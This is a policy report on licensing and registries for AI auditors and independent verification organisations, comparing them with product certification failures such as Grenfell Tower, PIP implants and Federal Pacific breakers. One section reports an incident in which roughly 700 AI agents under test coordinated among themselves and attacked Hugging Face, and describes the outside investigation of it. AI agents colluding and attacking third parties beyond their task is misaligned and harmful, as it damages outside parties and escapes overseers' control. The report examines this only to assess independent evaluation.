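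An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to publish standards for assessing AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis dated 1 July. The commission would have published minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded it. Each standard would have stated the type of system or use it applied to and when it was adopted and last revised. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, infrastructure and everything else. The final law has no commission. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups, but it need not produce an equivalent of UL 864 to audit against.

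### Virginia's study and Ohio's bill

Virginia's law only ordered a study, though the state is sometimes mentioned alongside California. The House committee version of February 2026, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. Each IVO would have filed an annual report that included a list of the AI systems it had verified, and the agency would have posted redacted versions online, creating a rudimentary directory.

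The Senate replaced the bill's text. The House accepted the substitute 84 to 14 on 10 March, and the governor approved it on 8 April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). The enacted version directs the legislature's technology commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026).

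Ohio's bill resembles the version that Virginia dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the attorney general would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each licence would name the risks that the organisation could verify and, where relevant, the market segment. An organisation might be licensed to verify only one risk in medical products, much as OSHA recognises laboratories for particular standards. The annual report would list every model and application verified.

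Unlike OSHA's programme, Ohio's would let each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and the attorney general would decide whether the plan was adequate. Two licensed organisations could therefore verify similar products against different definitions, and a hospital would have to read both plans to know whether the results were comparable. Two laboratories that list a lock to UL 294, by contrast, have used the same standard.

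The bill is also unusually severe. The attorney general would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a system it verified caused material harm of the type the organisation was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general could first offer a chance to correct the problem. This would discourage careless verification, but it might also discourage organisations from verifying systems used on patients, because even a very good diagnostic program will sometimes contribute to harm.

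| Scheme | Who it covers | What the state examines first | List of evaluated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA recognition | Testing laboratories | Competence for each standard, independence and control of the mark | In each laboratory's directory |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No examination of competence required by statute | None |
| California SB 813 | IVOs | Expertise, methods and independence, under criteria due by 2028 | None |
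| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | IVOs | A plan for each risk, and independence from the AI industry | In annual reports |

### What happens when companies choose their auditors

UL has taken manufacturers' fees for more than a century, and California's laws allow AI auditors to do the same. Under AB 1405, reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest. SB 813 allows market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. Whether such rules are enough is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

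In the state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. The regulator approved the auditors, so there was already something like a registry. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change this, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

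The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group continued to choose and pay auditors as before. For the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, without the auditors knowing in advance which ones.
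- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors in the control group reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. The auditors' readings tended to fall just under the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited responded to the more honest reports by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group.

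Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully about plants in the treatment group. This suggests that the problem lay more in how auditors were hired and paid than in who they were. A registry that only excluded bad auditors would have had little effect, because the same approved auditors produced both good and bad reports. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treatment group received all of them together.

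Gujarat also shows a weakness in SB 813's ban on paying for results. A plant did not need to make the fee depend on a clean report to put pressure on its auditor, because the auditor knew the plant could hire someone else the following year. The ban does not remove that pressure.

UL faces the same pressure in principle, but several things probably reduce it. A laboratory tests against a detailed published standard, so another laboratory can check the result. OSHA audits the laboratories, and fires and shocks can expose a bad listing. A large laboratory that listed an unsafe product to keep one customer's fee would also be risking its whole business. An AI auditor working without an agreed standard, for one of a handful of very large developers, would have fewer of these protections.

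### When the worst applicants want the seal most

Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Voluntary certification has an additional problem, which Benjamin Edelman studied in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Edelman compared the sites it certified with data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

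SiteAdvisor marked 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe's certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the other popular sites in the comparison. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less for having the seal. Edelman argued that this happened because TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, while sites with something to hide had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with stricter requirements, were somewhat safer than average.

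The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRUSTe, because its seal covered privacy practices and SiteAdvisor looked largely at other kinds of misconduct. But few visitors would have known the difference. Most of the certified sites were acceptable by SiteAdvisor's measure, but the seal failed because it didn't help visitors tell the good sites from the bad ones.

The same could happen with AI. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains the thinking behind IVOs, which are promoted by its publisher Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. Licensed organisations would compete to verify AI systems, and developers would opt in to earn a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Demanding verification should mostly attract developers who are confident of passing, but easy verification may appeal most to vendors whose products hospitals would otherwise avoid. Competition among IVOs could make easy verification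 even easier. An authority should therefore ask how many applicants to a voluntary scheme fail. About half failed in UL's early decades, so a pass gave some information about a product.

### An investigation without a fee

Some AI evaluators refuse developers' money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has this policy, and one of its investigations shows what the policy does and doesn't achieve.

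In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one on contract from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

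The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free credits to run its models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This seems less troubling than a fee of the same size, since manufacturers also give laboratories the products to be tested. Still, few non-profits could have bought the credits themselves, so how much analysis the researchers could do depended on how many credits OpenAI gave them. They used the credits partly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They list this among the limitations of their work.

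OpenAI's control over access matters more than the credits. It decided which dates and questions were in scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their engagement. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI did provide much broader data for the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The published report is also unflattering. It finds that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and it notes several places where OpenAI redacted material.

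In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that developers might stop inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are this candid. Auditors want to be invited back whether or not they are paid, and this pressure is nearly the same as the one that distorted the reports in Gujarat.

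California's new rules would barely apply to this case. The investigation was not an audit of compliance with state law, so METR would probably not have needed to register under AB 1405. SB 813 requires the agency to consider how an IVO manages financial relationships, but it doesn't mention free computing or restrictions on what an evaluator may publish. When the agency writes its criteria, it could require IVOs to disclose both.

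### Are auditor registries premature?

Business groups opposed AB 1405, arguing that there was not yet an AI auditing profession to register. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and a way to judge the quality of auditors. Bennett said that without these, a registry would promote inconsistent audits and breed distrust. In a letter quoted in the July committee analysis, the Chamber and three technology associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources to carry out complex audits.

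The objection has some force. OSHA can recognise a laboratory for UL 294 because that standard already exists. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so it allows for audits where no such standard exists. Two auditors could both appear in the registry and comply with the law, yet mean quite different things by a satisfactory audit. A busy hospital might not notice the difference. AB 1405 also requires auditors to display their official state number on advertising for covered audits, where it looks reassuring.

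Supporters compared AI auditors with accountants. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive told the same hearing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. The comparison is a reason to want audits, but it doesn't resolve Bennett's point, because accountants have detailed standards to audit against.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a better reply in its analysis. It noted that several California bills had tried to require independent AI audits, and that none had become law with that requirement intact. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who could conduct audits, by what standards and with what accountability. On this view, the business groups had made a good case for building the framework. Legislators won't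 require audits until there are credible auditors, and few firms will invest in becoming credible auditors without that requirement.

The history of UL is another reason to start early. Merrill's laboratory had been testing products for nine years before it published its first standard in 1903. Experience of testing can lead to standards if auditors disclose their methods and somebody compares them. The procedures that AB 1405 requires auditors to publish could help, unless auditors redact the most useful details. Standards for AI are also beginning to appear, including UL 3115 for AI-based products and ISO/IEC 42001 for how organisations manage AI.

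A registry seems reasonable as a first step but would be risky as a basis for approval. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who is sympathetic to California's legislation, told MLex (2026) that it was only the first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. A hospital that finds an auditor in the registry in 2029 will still have to judge the auditor's methods itself, unless the agency has designated IVOs and published convincing criteria by then.

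### Proposals for making evaluators more reliable

The British government would begin with individual auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it plans a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who evaluate AI, leading to professional certification or registration. It would leave accrediting whole firms until standards are more mature. This avoids accrediting firms against a standard that doesn't exist yet, and a professional who could lose a qualification has a reason to resist a client. But the Gujarat results are a reason for caution, because those auditors also had official approval to lose.

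Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed changing how evaluators are funded. According to the committee analysis, its 2026 policy framework would require developers of advanced AI to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The government would publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and provide public money or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators did not depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators could publish criticism of a developer's risk report and conduct, subject to confidentiality. Anthropic would be one of the companies evaluated, and its proposal deals more directly than California's laws with the restrictions that METR accepted. But developers would apparently still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator could still worry about not being invited back.

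The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have a federal centre license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and receive their audit results. The centre could suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted material. Illinois's legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 315, in 2026. It would require large developers to have annual third-party audits and publish summaries. The audit reports would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people involved. Because these audits would be compulsory, the problem Edelman found with voluntary seals would largely disappear.

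None of these proposals, as the committee describes them, includes the random assignment of auditors that Duflo and colleagues tested. Random assignment would be awkward for AI, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and a developer might reasonably object to opening its systems to an auditor it didn't choose. Repeat measurements would be easier to adopt. The federal centre in the draft bill would also evaluate AI systems itself, so it could repeat a sample of the IVOs' tests without announcing which ones. Hospitals could rerun part of a vendor's audit on their own past cases and report any large discrepancy to whoever licensed the auditor.

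## When certificates proved wrong, and who answered for it

The auditors in Gujarat had official approval and still reported false readings. Product certificates have also proved wrong, sometimes with far worse results. The best-documented cases involve the cladding and insulation on a London tower block, a French brand of breast implant, an American brand of circuit breaker, and counterfeit electrical goods.

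### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a fourth-floor kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry found that the flames spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, made of thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE, and they had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the inquiry's final report, traces how the certificate came to be wrong.

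The BBA issued the certificate in January 2008 and wrote on its front page that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Official guidance accepted either Class 0, a British fire rating, or the European Class B for the outside walls of buildings over 18 metres tall. The certificate also gave the panels a Class B rating. It covered both panels riveted flat to a frame and panels folded into trays, called cassettes, and hung on rails.

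A French laboratory had tested the riveted and cassette forms on the same day in December 2004, and the cassettes performed far worse. Arconic gave the BBA the riveted result and withheld the other, although its contract required it to disclose both. The BBA had no Class 0 test of the polyethylene panels, because the results it relied on came from a fire-retardant version. In 2011 the laboratory rated the cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower, Class E, close to the bottom of the European scale.

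Arconic's concealment is only part of the explanation. The laboratory had stated in its report on the riveted panels that the rating applied only to that form, so the BBA had good reason to ask for a test of the cassettes. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that, between the first assessment and the fire, nobody at the BBA had expertise in how materials react to fire. They hold both Arconic and the BBA responsible for the Class 0 wording.

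The BBA also had a chance to correct the certificate before the panels went up. It reviewed certificates at least every three years, and during the review that began in October 2013 it wrote to Arconic at least twelve times for information. In February 2014 Arconic told its sales staff that all Reynobond 55 PE was now Class E, but it didn't tell the BBA. In April Arconic's British sales representative sent the unchanged certificate to Grenfell's cladding contractor.

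In January 2015 the BBA gave up waiting and completed the review from public material such as Arconic's brochures. It could have threatened to suspend the certificate, but at the time it did not suspend certificates over unanswered letters. There is evidence that the laboratory's public database contained summaries of the newer ratings, so a search there might have exposed the error. The European test certificates also expired after five years, so anyone who had opened the original file would have known that newer results ought to exist.

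### Insulation approved in its maker's own words

Most of the insulation behind the panels was Celotex RS5000. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership body for council inspectors, issued its certificate. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 59* describes how LABC made money from its influence over those inspectors by selling certificates to manufacturers. LABC's marketing material promised Celotex a "fast track" because councils would not have to repeat the assessment. Section 90.7 of the NEC also lets inspectors avoid repeating assessments, but this is only useful if the original assessment is sound.

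LABC's certificate of August 2014 described RS5000 as acceptable in buildings over 18 metres tall. This claim was based on a BS 8414 fire test, which tests a complete wall, so the result applied only to walls built the same way. The test wall had outer panels of cement fibre, which are much harder to burn than the panels on Grenfell Tower, and it contained magnesium oxide boards that the test report didn't mention.

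Celotex had supplied the wording, and LABC copied it from an email, including a typing error. A Celotex manager later accepted that the wording was deliberately misleading, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate*. LABC's peer reviewers had voted for the product before anyone at LABC had seen the classification report, which set out what the test result covered. When the report arrived, LABC's assessor noticed that it covered only the system tested and asked whether the certificate should be equally narrow. The scheme's manager agreed but added that the construction was fairly standard, and LABC issued the broad version anyway.

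Three months later, Celotex asked LABC to hide a revised certificate while they settled the wording, and LABC took it off its website. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no evidence that LABC told Celotex the old certificate was invalid or warned inspectors. Copies of the old certificate still showed it as valid until August 2015. If a registry deletes an entry, visitors likewise can't tell whether the product lost its certificate or never had one. Keeping the entry and marking it as withdrawn would be safer.

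LABC had made a similar mistake with K15, a rival insulation made by Kingspan. Herefordshire's council assessed it for LABC because Kingspan had a site nearby, not because of any technical expertise, according to inquiry findings reposted by Hereford Voice. The surveyor concluded from K15's Class 0 rating that it was a "material of limited combustibility", a stricter category, and cited the BBA's certificate in support.

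Some K15 ended up on Grenfell Tower as well. The cladding contractor's site manager substituted it for RS5000 to avoid a week's delay. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the main contractor's witnesses had never seen K15's certificates, and nobody told building control about the product, so its inspector didn't know to look it up.

### What the inspectors read

John Hoban, the council surveyor who inspected the refurbishment, told the inquiry that building control teams accepted BBA certificates "without question". Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector ‘fell below the standards of a competent surveyor’* reported that he said of the cladding certificate, "maybe I just looked at the first page". Construction Management's *Grenfell heartbroken building control officer accepts serious failings* reported that its fire details were in section six.

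A surveyor who read as far as section six would have seen that some results came from fire-retardant panels and that other colours might perform differently. The BBA considered that the certificate covered only three combinations of colour and finish, and Grenfell's panels, which were Smoke Silver and Pure White, were not among them. Reading the whole certificate would not have revealed the withheld cassette test, but it should have prompted the surveyor to ask for the test reports.

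Hoban also looked up the insulation online, read that it was suitable for tall buildings, and read no further. At the time, the council had replaced several retired surveyors with one graduate, and he was overworked. He was also reassured because he thought the fire consultants Exova were advising on the project. He did not know that they had left it in 2014 and were giving only informal advice.

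The National House Building Council (NHBC), which also inspects buildings, did better with RS5000. It inspects new homes and provides warranties on them, but had no part in the Grenfell refurbishment. In September 2014 one of its managers wrote that Celotex had no relevant test certificate showing that RS5000 suited buildings over 18 metres tall, and NHBC later rejected the product on a high-rise in Deptford. NHBC saw that the claim was too broad by comparing it with the test, without knowing about the undisclosed boards. One of its surveyors had completed a master's degree in fire and explosion engineering in 2013, which may have helped. Before that, NHBC had gone five years without a fire specialist.

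### Who checked the certifier

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assessed the BBA much as OSHA assesses American laboratories. UKAS's policy was to conduct a technical review of each certification scheme every four years, but it reviewed the BBA's cladding scheme only once between 2008 and 2016.

A month after the fire, UKAS sent assessors to examine the Reynobond certificate. They reported that appropriate test data supported it, but they had missed that the data covered only riveted panels. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. UKAS had also relied on certifiers to report their own serious errors. The BBA discovered one in its K15 certificate in 2014 but did not report it or record it where UKAS would find it. The only sanction UKAS could impose was to suspend or withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary.

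UKAS has since changed its terms so that confidentiality no longer binds it in cases of fraud or danger to health. The inquiry went further, recommending that a new construction regulator issue certificates itself, that each certificate include all the test results supporting it, and that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history. In 2025 the government accepted the case for a single regulator but refused to let it issue certificates, because certifying products would give it a conflict of interest. Publishing the test results is probably the most useful of these ideas for a registry. Even if Arconic had gone on hiding the cassette test, a reader who found only a riveted test would have known that a cassette test was missing.

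### Breast implants and the audit of a quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark. Manufacturers of high-risk medical devices had to engage a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government to check them, rather than simply declare their own compliance. PIP engaged TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which audited its quality system and certified that it met the requirements. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains that in 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial rather than medical-grade silicone.

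TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They didn't inspect the company's business records or have the implants examined. Surgeons were also unlikely to notice the fraud, since they received sealed products with the proper mark. An unannounced visit to take samples could have exposed it, as could comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. An AI auditor who reviewed a developer's procedures without ever running its product could be deceived in the same way.

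Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and later removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). Schmitt argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV Rheinland that the company was not using the approved silicone.

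The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records (European Sources Online, 2017). But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. As Palmer and Campbell (2017) emphasise in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court also held that a notified body's role is to protect the device's end users, but it left national courts to decide whether those users could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later.

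French courts reached conflicting decisions. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015. France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) reported that the company had "a nightmare time in national courts" even before the European ruling. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, uses the cases to show how hard it is to connect rules for approving products in advance with liability for defects afterwards.

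A French court also sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples. This is a considerable improvement on audits arranged in advance, although five years is a long time between surprise visits.

### Circuit breakers listed on false evidence

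A circuit breaker should trip, cutting off the current, when a circuit is overloaded. Federal Pacific Electric, an American manufacturer, sold its Stab-Lok breakers with UL's label, which certified that they tripped within UL's limits, but many did not. In June 1980 Federal Pacific's parent company, Reliance Electric, reported this to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The commission's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration requirements (CPSC, 1983).

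Reliance stated in a 1982 financial filing that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval through "deceptive and improper practices" (LegalReader, *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes*, 2018). A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud in testing and labelling its circuit breakers (InspectAPedia, *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels*, 2024).

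An inspector had almost no chance of noticing the problem, because a breaker that won't trip carries current normally until there is an overload, and under section 90.7 inspectors don't have to examine the insides of listed equipment. UL could have caught it by buying breakers from ordinary shops, without telling the manufacturer, and testing them.

The agency closed its investigation in 1983 because its data did not establish that the breakers posed a serious risk of injury. That does not show the breakers are safe, so it should not reassure their owners. *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a timeline on an electricians' forum, attributes the end of the agency's testing to cost. It also says that Federal Pacific later lost its UL listings, and that in 1981 it offered to replace or modify some commercial and industrial breakers but no residential ones. Removing a product from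 a directory warns future buyers but does nothing about units already installed. Similarly, if an AI system lost its registry entry, someone would need to tell the hospitals using it.

### Forged marks

For UL's *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016), engineers tested 400 counterfeit phone chargers, which carried unauthorised UL marks, according to Gizmodo Australia. Only three passed the electric strength test, which applies a high voltage to check the insulation between the mains and the phone. Twelve leaked enough current to electrocute somebody. UL has an interest in discrediting fakes, but the British charity Electrical Safety First reported nearly the same result in *Counterfeit and imitation Apple chargers*, with 63 of the 64 chargers tested failing at least one electrical or mechanical test.

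No certifier had evaluated these products, so none had made a mistake about them. Buyers saw a familiar mark and had no reason to doubt it. Looking the product up may not help much, because a careful counterfeiter copies a real model number and the search then returns a genuine listing.

Professionals have had the same trouble with counterfeit "Square D" circuit breakers, which can fail to trip. American suppliers recalled about 144,000 of them in three recalls in just over a year (CPSC, *Scott Electric Co Inc Recalls Counterfeit Circuit Breakers Due To Fire Hazard*, 2006; *Connecticut Electric Recalls Counterfeit Square D Circuit Breakers Due To Fire Hazard*, 2007; *North American Breaker Co. Recalls Counterfeit Circuit Breakers Due to Fire Hazard*, 2007). According to the last notice, one sign of a genuine breaker is an amp rating painted in white on the switch. An electrician who knew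 to look for this could check it in seconds, but buying from the manufacturer's authorised distributors is more dependable.

### Which check catches which failure

| Cause | Where it happened | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False or withheld evidence | Reynobond, RS5000, Federal Pacific | Test history direct from the laboratory; tests of units bought in shops |
| Wording wider than the test | BBA and LABC certificates | Comparing the certificate with the test report |
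| No check of the product itself | PIP | Unannounced sampling; purchase records |
| Forged mark | Phone chargers, "Square D" breakers | Comparison with a genuine unit; tracing the supplier |
| Use outside the scope | Colour of Grenfell's panels; RS5000 behind plastic-cored cladding | Comparing the installation with the certificate's conditions |

An inspector who only searched for the model number would have accepted nearly all of these products. Reading the conditions would have exposed the misuse of RS5000 and the wrong colour of panel, but not the problems with PIP or Federal Pacific, where the certifier was wrong about the product. Downstream authorities can't fix such errors by checking more carefully, so they depend on the certifier to examine real products and on someone else to examine the certifier.

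### Who can be sued

Inspectors and their employers are usually safe from lawsuits in the United States. Under the public duty doctrine, which many states follow, a building department owes the public as a whole, rather than any individual, a duty to enforce the code. A person hurt because an inspector missed a violation normally can't claim damages unless the department had a special relationship with them, for example because an inspector gave them a direct assurance. Some state courts have rejected the doctrine, but statutes often grant immunity as well. The International Building Code also protects officials from personal liability if they act in good faith and without malice.

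English law reaches a similar result in many cases. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council that had approved defective foundations was not liable for a homeowner's financial loss. The usual justification is that a city that had to pay for every defect it missed would in effect insure every building, and might choose to inspect fewer of them.

A hospital that approves an AI program would often have less protection from liability than a building inspector, because the hospital also treats the patients. A registry entry might help the hospital show that it chose the program with reasonable care, but the entry would be weak evidence if the hospital had used the program outside the entry's scope.

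American certifiers have no comparable immunity, and courts have been willing to hear claims against them. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (Steel, 1967), a person injured when a UL-listed fire extinguisher exploded sued UL in federal court in Delaware. UL asked for judgment without a trial, but Judge Steel refused to dismiss the negligence claim. He ruled that UL could owe a duty of care to someone who had never paid it or dealt with it, but did not decide whether UL had been careless.

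In *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a buyer slipped on a vinyl floor in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, which belonged to the magazine's publisher, Hearst. The buyer alleged that Hearst had examined the shoes carelessly or not at all, as Lexplug's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* summarises. A Californian trial court dismissed the case. In 1969 the appeal court revived the claim for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that Hearst had encouraged the public to rely on its seal and profited when they did. The court refused to hold Hearst liable regardless of fault. If the design was sound and one pair was badly made, the manufacturer was responsible.

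California courts have also limited a certifier's duty to what it undertook to check. *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (Fybel, 2003) concerned a man who had repaired small appliances and died after exposure to the asbestos in them. His family argued that UL had guaranteed his safety by certifying the appliances. The appeal court upheld judgment for UL because it had not undertaken to test for the danger of asbestos. A precise statement of scope therefore protects the certifier as well as informing the user. An AI auditor who certified a program as "safe" would take on a much broader duty than one who certified its accuracy on chest X-rays from adults.

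Even when a certifier owes a duty of care, these claims are hard to win. A wrong certificate doesn't prove carelessness, since a certifier deceived by the manufacturer may have done everything a reasonable certifier would do. The injured person has to show what the certifier should have done differently, usually with documents that only the certifier and the manufacturer hold. Lawsuits are also slow. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents of Grenfell settled civil claims against a group of companies and public bodies in 2023, nearly six years after the fire.

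### When everyone relies on someone else

At Grenfell, the council's surveyor relied on the BBA's certificate, the BBA relied on Arconic for the test results, and UKAS relied on the BBA to report its own errors. LABC relied on Celotex for the wording of its certificate. The apparent layers of protection therefore depended mostly on what two manufacturers chose to disclose.

The manufacturers, meanwhile, placed responsibility on others. Arconic told the inquiry that designers had to make sure the panels suited the building. Celotex staff had instructions to tell customers that building control would judge compliance. Moore-Bick and colleagues accept Arconic's argument up to a point, but a designer can judge this properly only if the manufacturer has supplied the necessary information.

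Liability can counteract this if each organisation knows that another's approval won't excuse it. California's SB 813 goes partway by making an audit relevant but not conclusive in court. A hospital could also record, for each AI system it approves, which claims its own staff verified and which they took from the registry, so that gaps would be visible before anyone was hurt.

### Do certified products cause less harm?

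The failures described here are a biased sample, because products that work properly don't prompt public inquiries and certifiers reject dangerous products that the public never hears about. Judging the system fairly would require knowing how often listed and unlisted products of the same kind injure people. Such figures are scarce, but New York City's experience with electric bicycles offers something fairly close to that comparison.

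The lithium-ion batteries in these bikes can catch fire violently. The fire department attributed 13 fires to them in 2019 and 44 in 2020, according to FireRescue1. The City reported a total of 666 fires, 28 deaths and 412 injuries from 2019 to late 2023. Since September 2023, a city law has banned selling or renting e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries unless they are certified to the relevant UL standards.

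Deaths then fell sharply. FDNY, the city's fire department, counted 18 in 2023 and six in 2024, and FireRescue1 (2026) reports one in 2025. UL Standards & Engagement's *Deaths from NYC e-bike fires fell to one in 2025* links the fall to the law in its headline. The publisher is part of the UL family, but the article also mentions a trade-in scheme for delivery workers, a pilot of public charging stations and safety training.

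Fires rose from 268 in 2023 to 277 in 2024, the law's first full year. Deaths per 100 fires dropped from about seven to about two, which suggests that people were surviving the fires that still happened. Public advice to charge batteries outdoors and away from exits could explain that at least as well as better batteries. FDNY's *This Bill Will Save Lives* gives public messaging an important part of the credit. One bad fire could also noticeably change figures this small.

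A fatal battery fire in Queens in 2026 shows how much the circumstances matter. A tenant had left the battery charging between the front door and a bedroom, so the people inside could not leave safely by the door. FDNY (2026) called the death the first of the year from a battery fire that also occurred that year.

But the flat number of fires doesn't prove that certification failed. The law banned shops from selling uncertified batteries but did not remove the ones people already had. It also needed enforcement, and in 2024 the fire department inspected 585 e-bike shops and issued 426 summonses. If the number of e-bikes was rising, a steady number of fires could even mean that the average e-bike had become safer.

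Investigators say that the batteries that explode are usually uncertified. How strongly this supports certification depends on what share of the batteries people ride with are certified. Suppose that 80 per cent of the fires involved uncertified batteries. If half of all batteries in use were certified, the uncertified ones would be four times as likely to catch fire as the certified ones, but if only 20 per cent were certified, the risk would be the same for both.

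The fire department could settle much of this by recording whether each burnt battery was certified and by surveying a sample of batteries in use. Health authorities could collect equivalent figures for AI from the start if incident reports included the system's registry entry and version, and if hospitals counted the patients they used it on.

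## Testing an AI system against a standard

New York could require certified batteries in e-bikes because UL standards for them already existed. A health authority that wanted to require certified AI would first have to find a suitable standard, and would need to know what passing it proves.

A good product standard defines a hazard, a test that any competent laboratory can repeat, and a pass mark. UL 1034, one of the standards for the magnetic lock on the office door, has all three. The hazard is that someone forces the door, the tests use a steady pull and a steel ram, and the lock passes if it holds.

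Many AI hazards have been defined, and certifiers' lists of them overlap heavily, usually including unreliable results, bias, leaks of personal data and loss of human control. Repeatable tests exist for some tasks, such as matching faces or sorting images into categories, but pass marks are much rarer. A general AI standard probably could not set the number of fractures a program may miss per thousand X-rays, because the acceptable number depends on whether a radiologist also reads the X-rays.

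### UL 3115 and its first certificates

UL published UL 3115, its requirements for the safety of AI-based products, on 31 October 2025. It is an "outline of investigation", which UL Solutions (2025) defines as criteria the company develops for new technologies without an established UL standard. UL 864 and UL 294, by contrast, are consensus standards, so committees of manufacturers, users, officials and others vote on the text, and outsiders can comment on drafts. With UL 3115, the company that wrote the requirements also judges products against them and charges for it.

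In UL Solutions' interview *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains that UL can update an outline quickly and that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a standard. Quick updates suit a technology that changes every few months, but two certificates issued a year apart could rest on different requirements, and no outside committee would have voted on the change.

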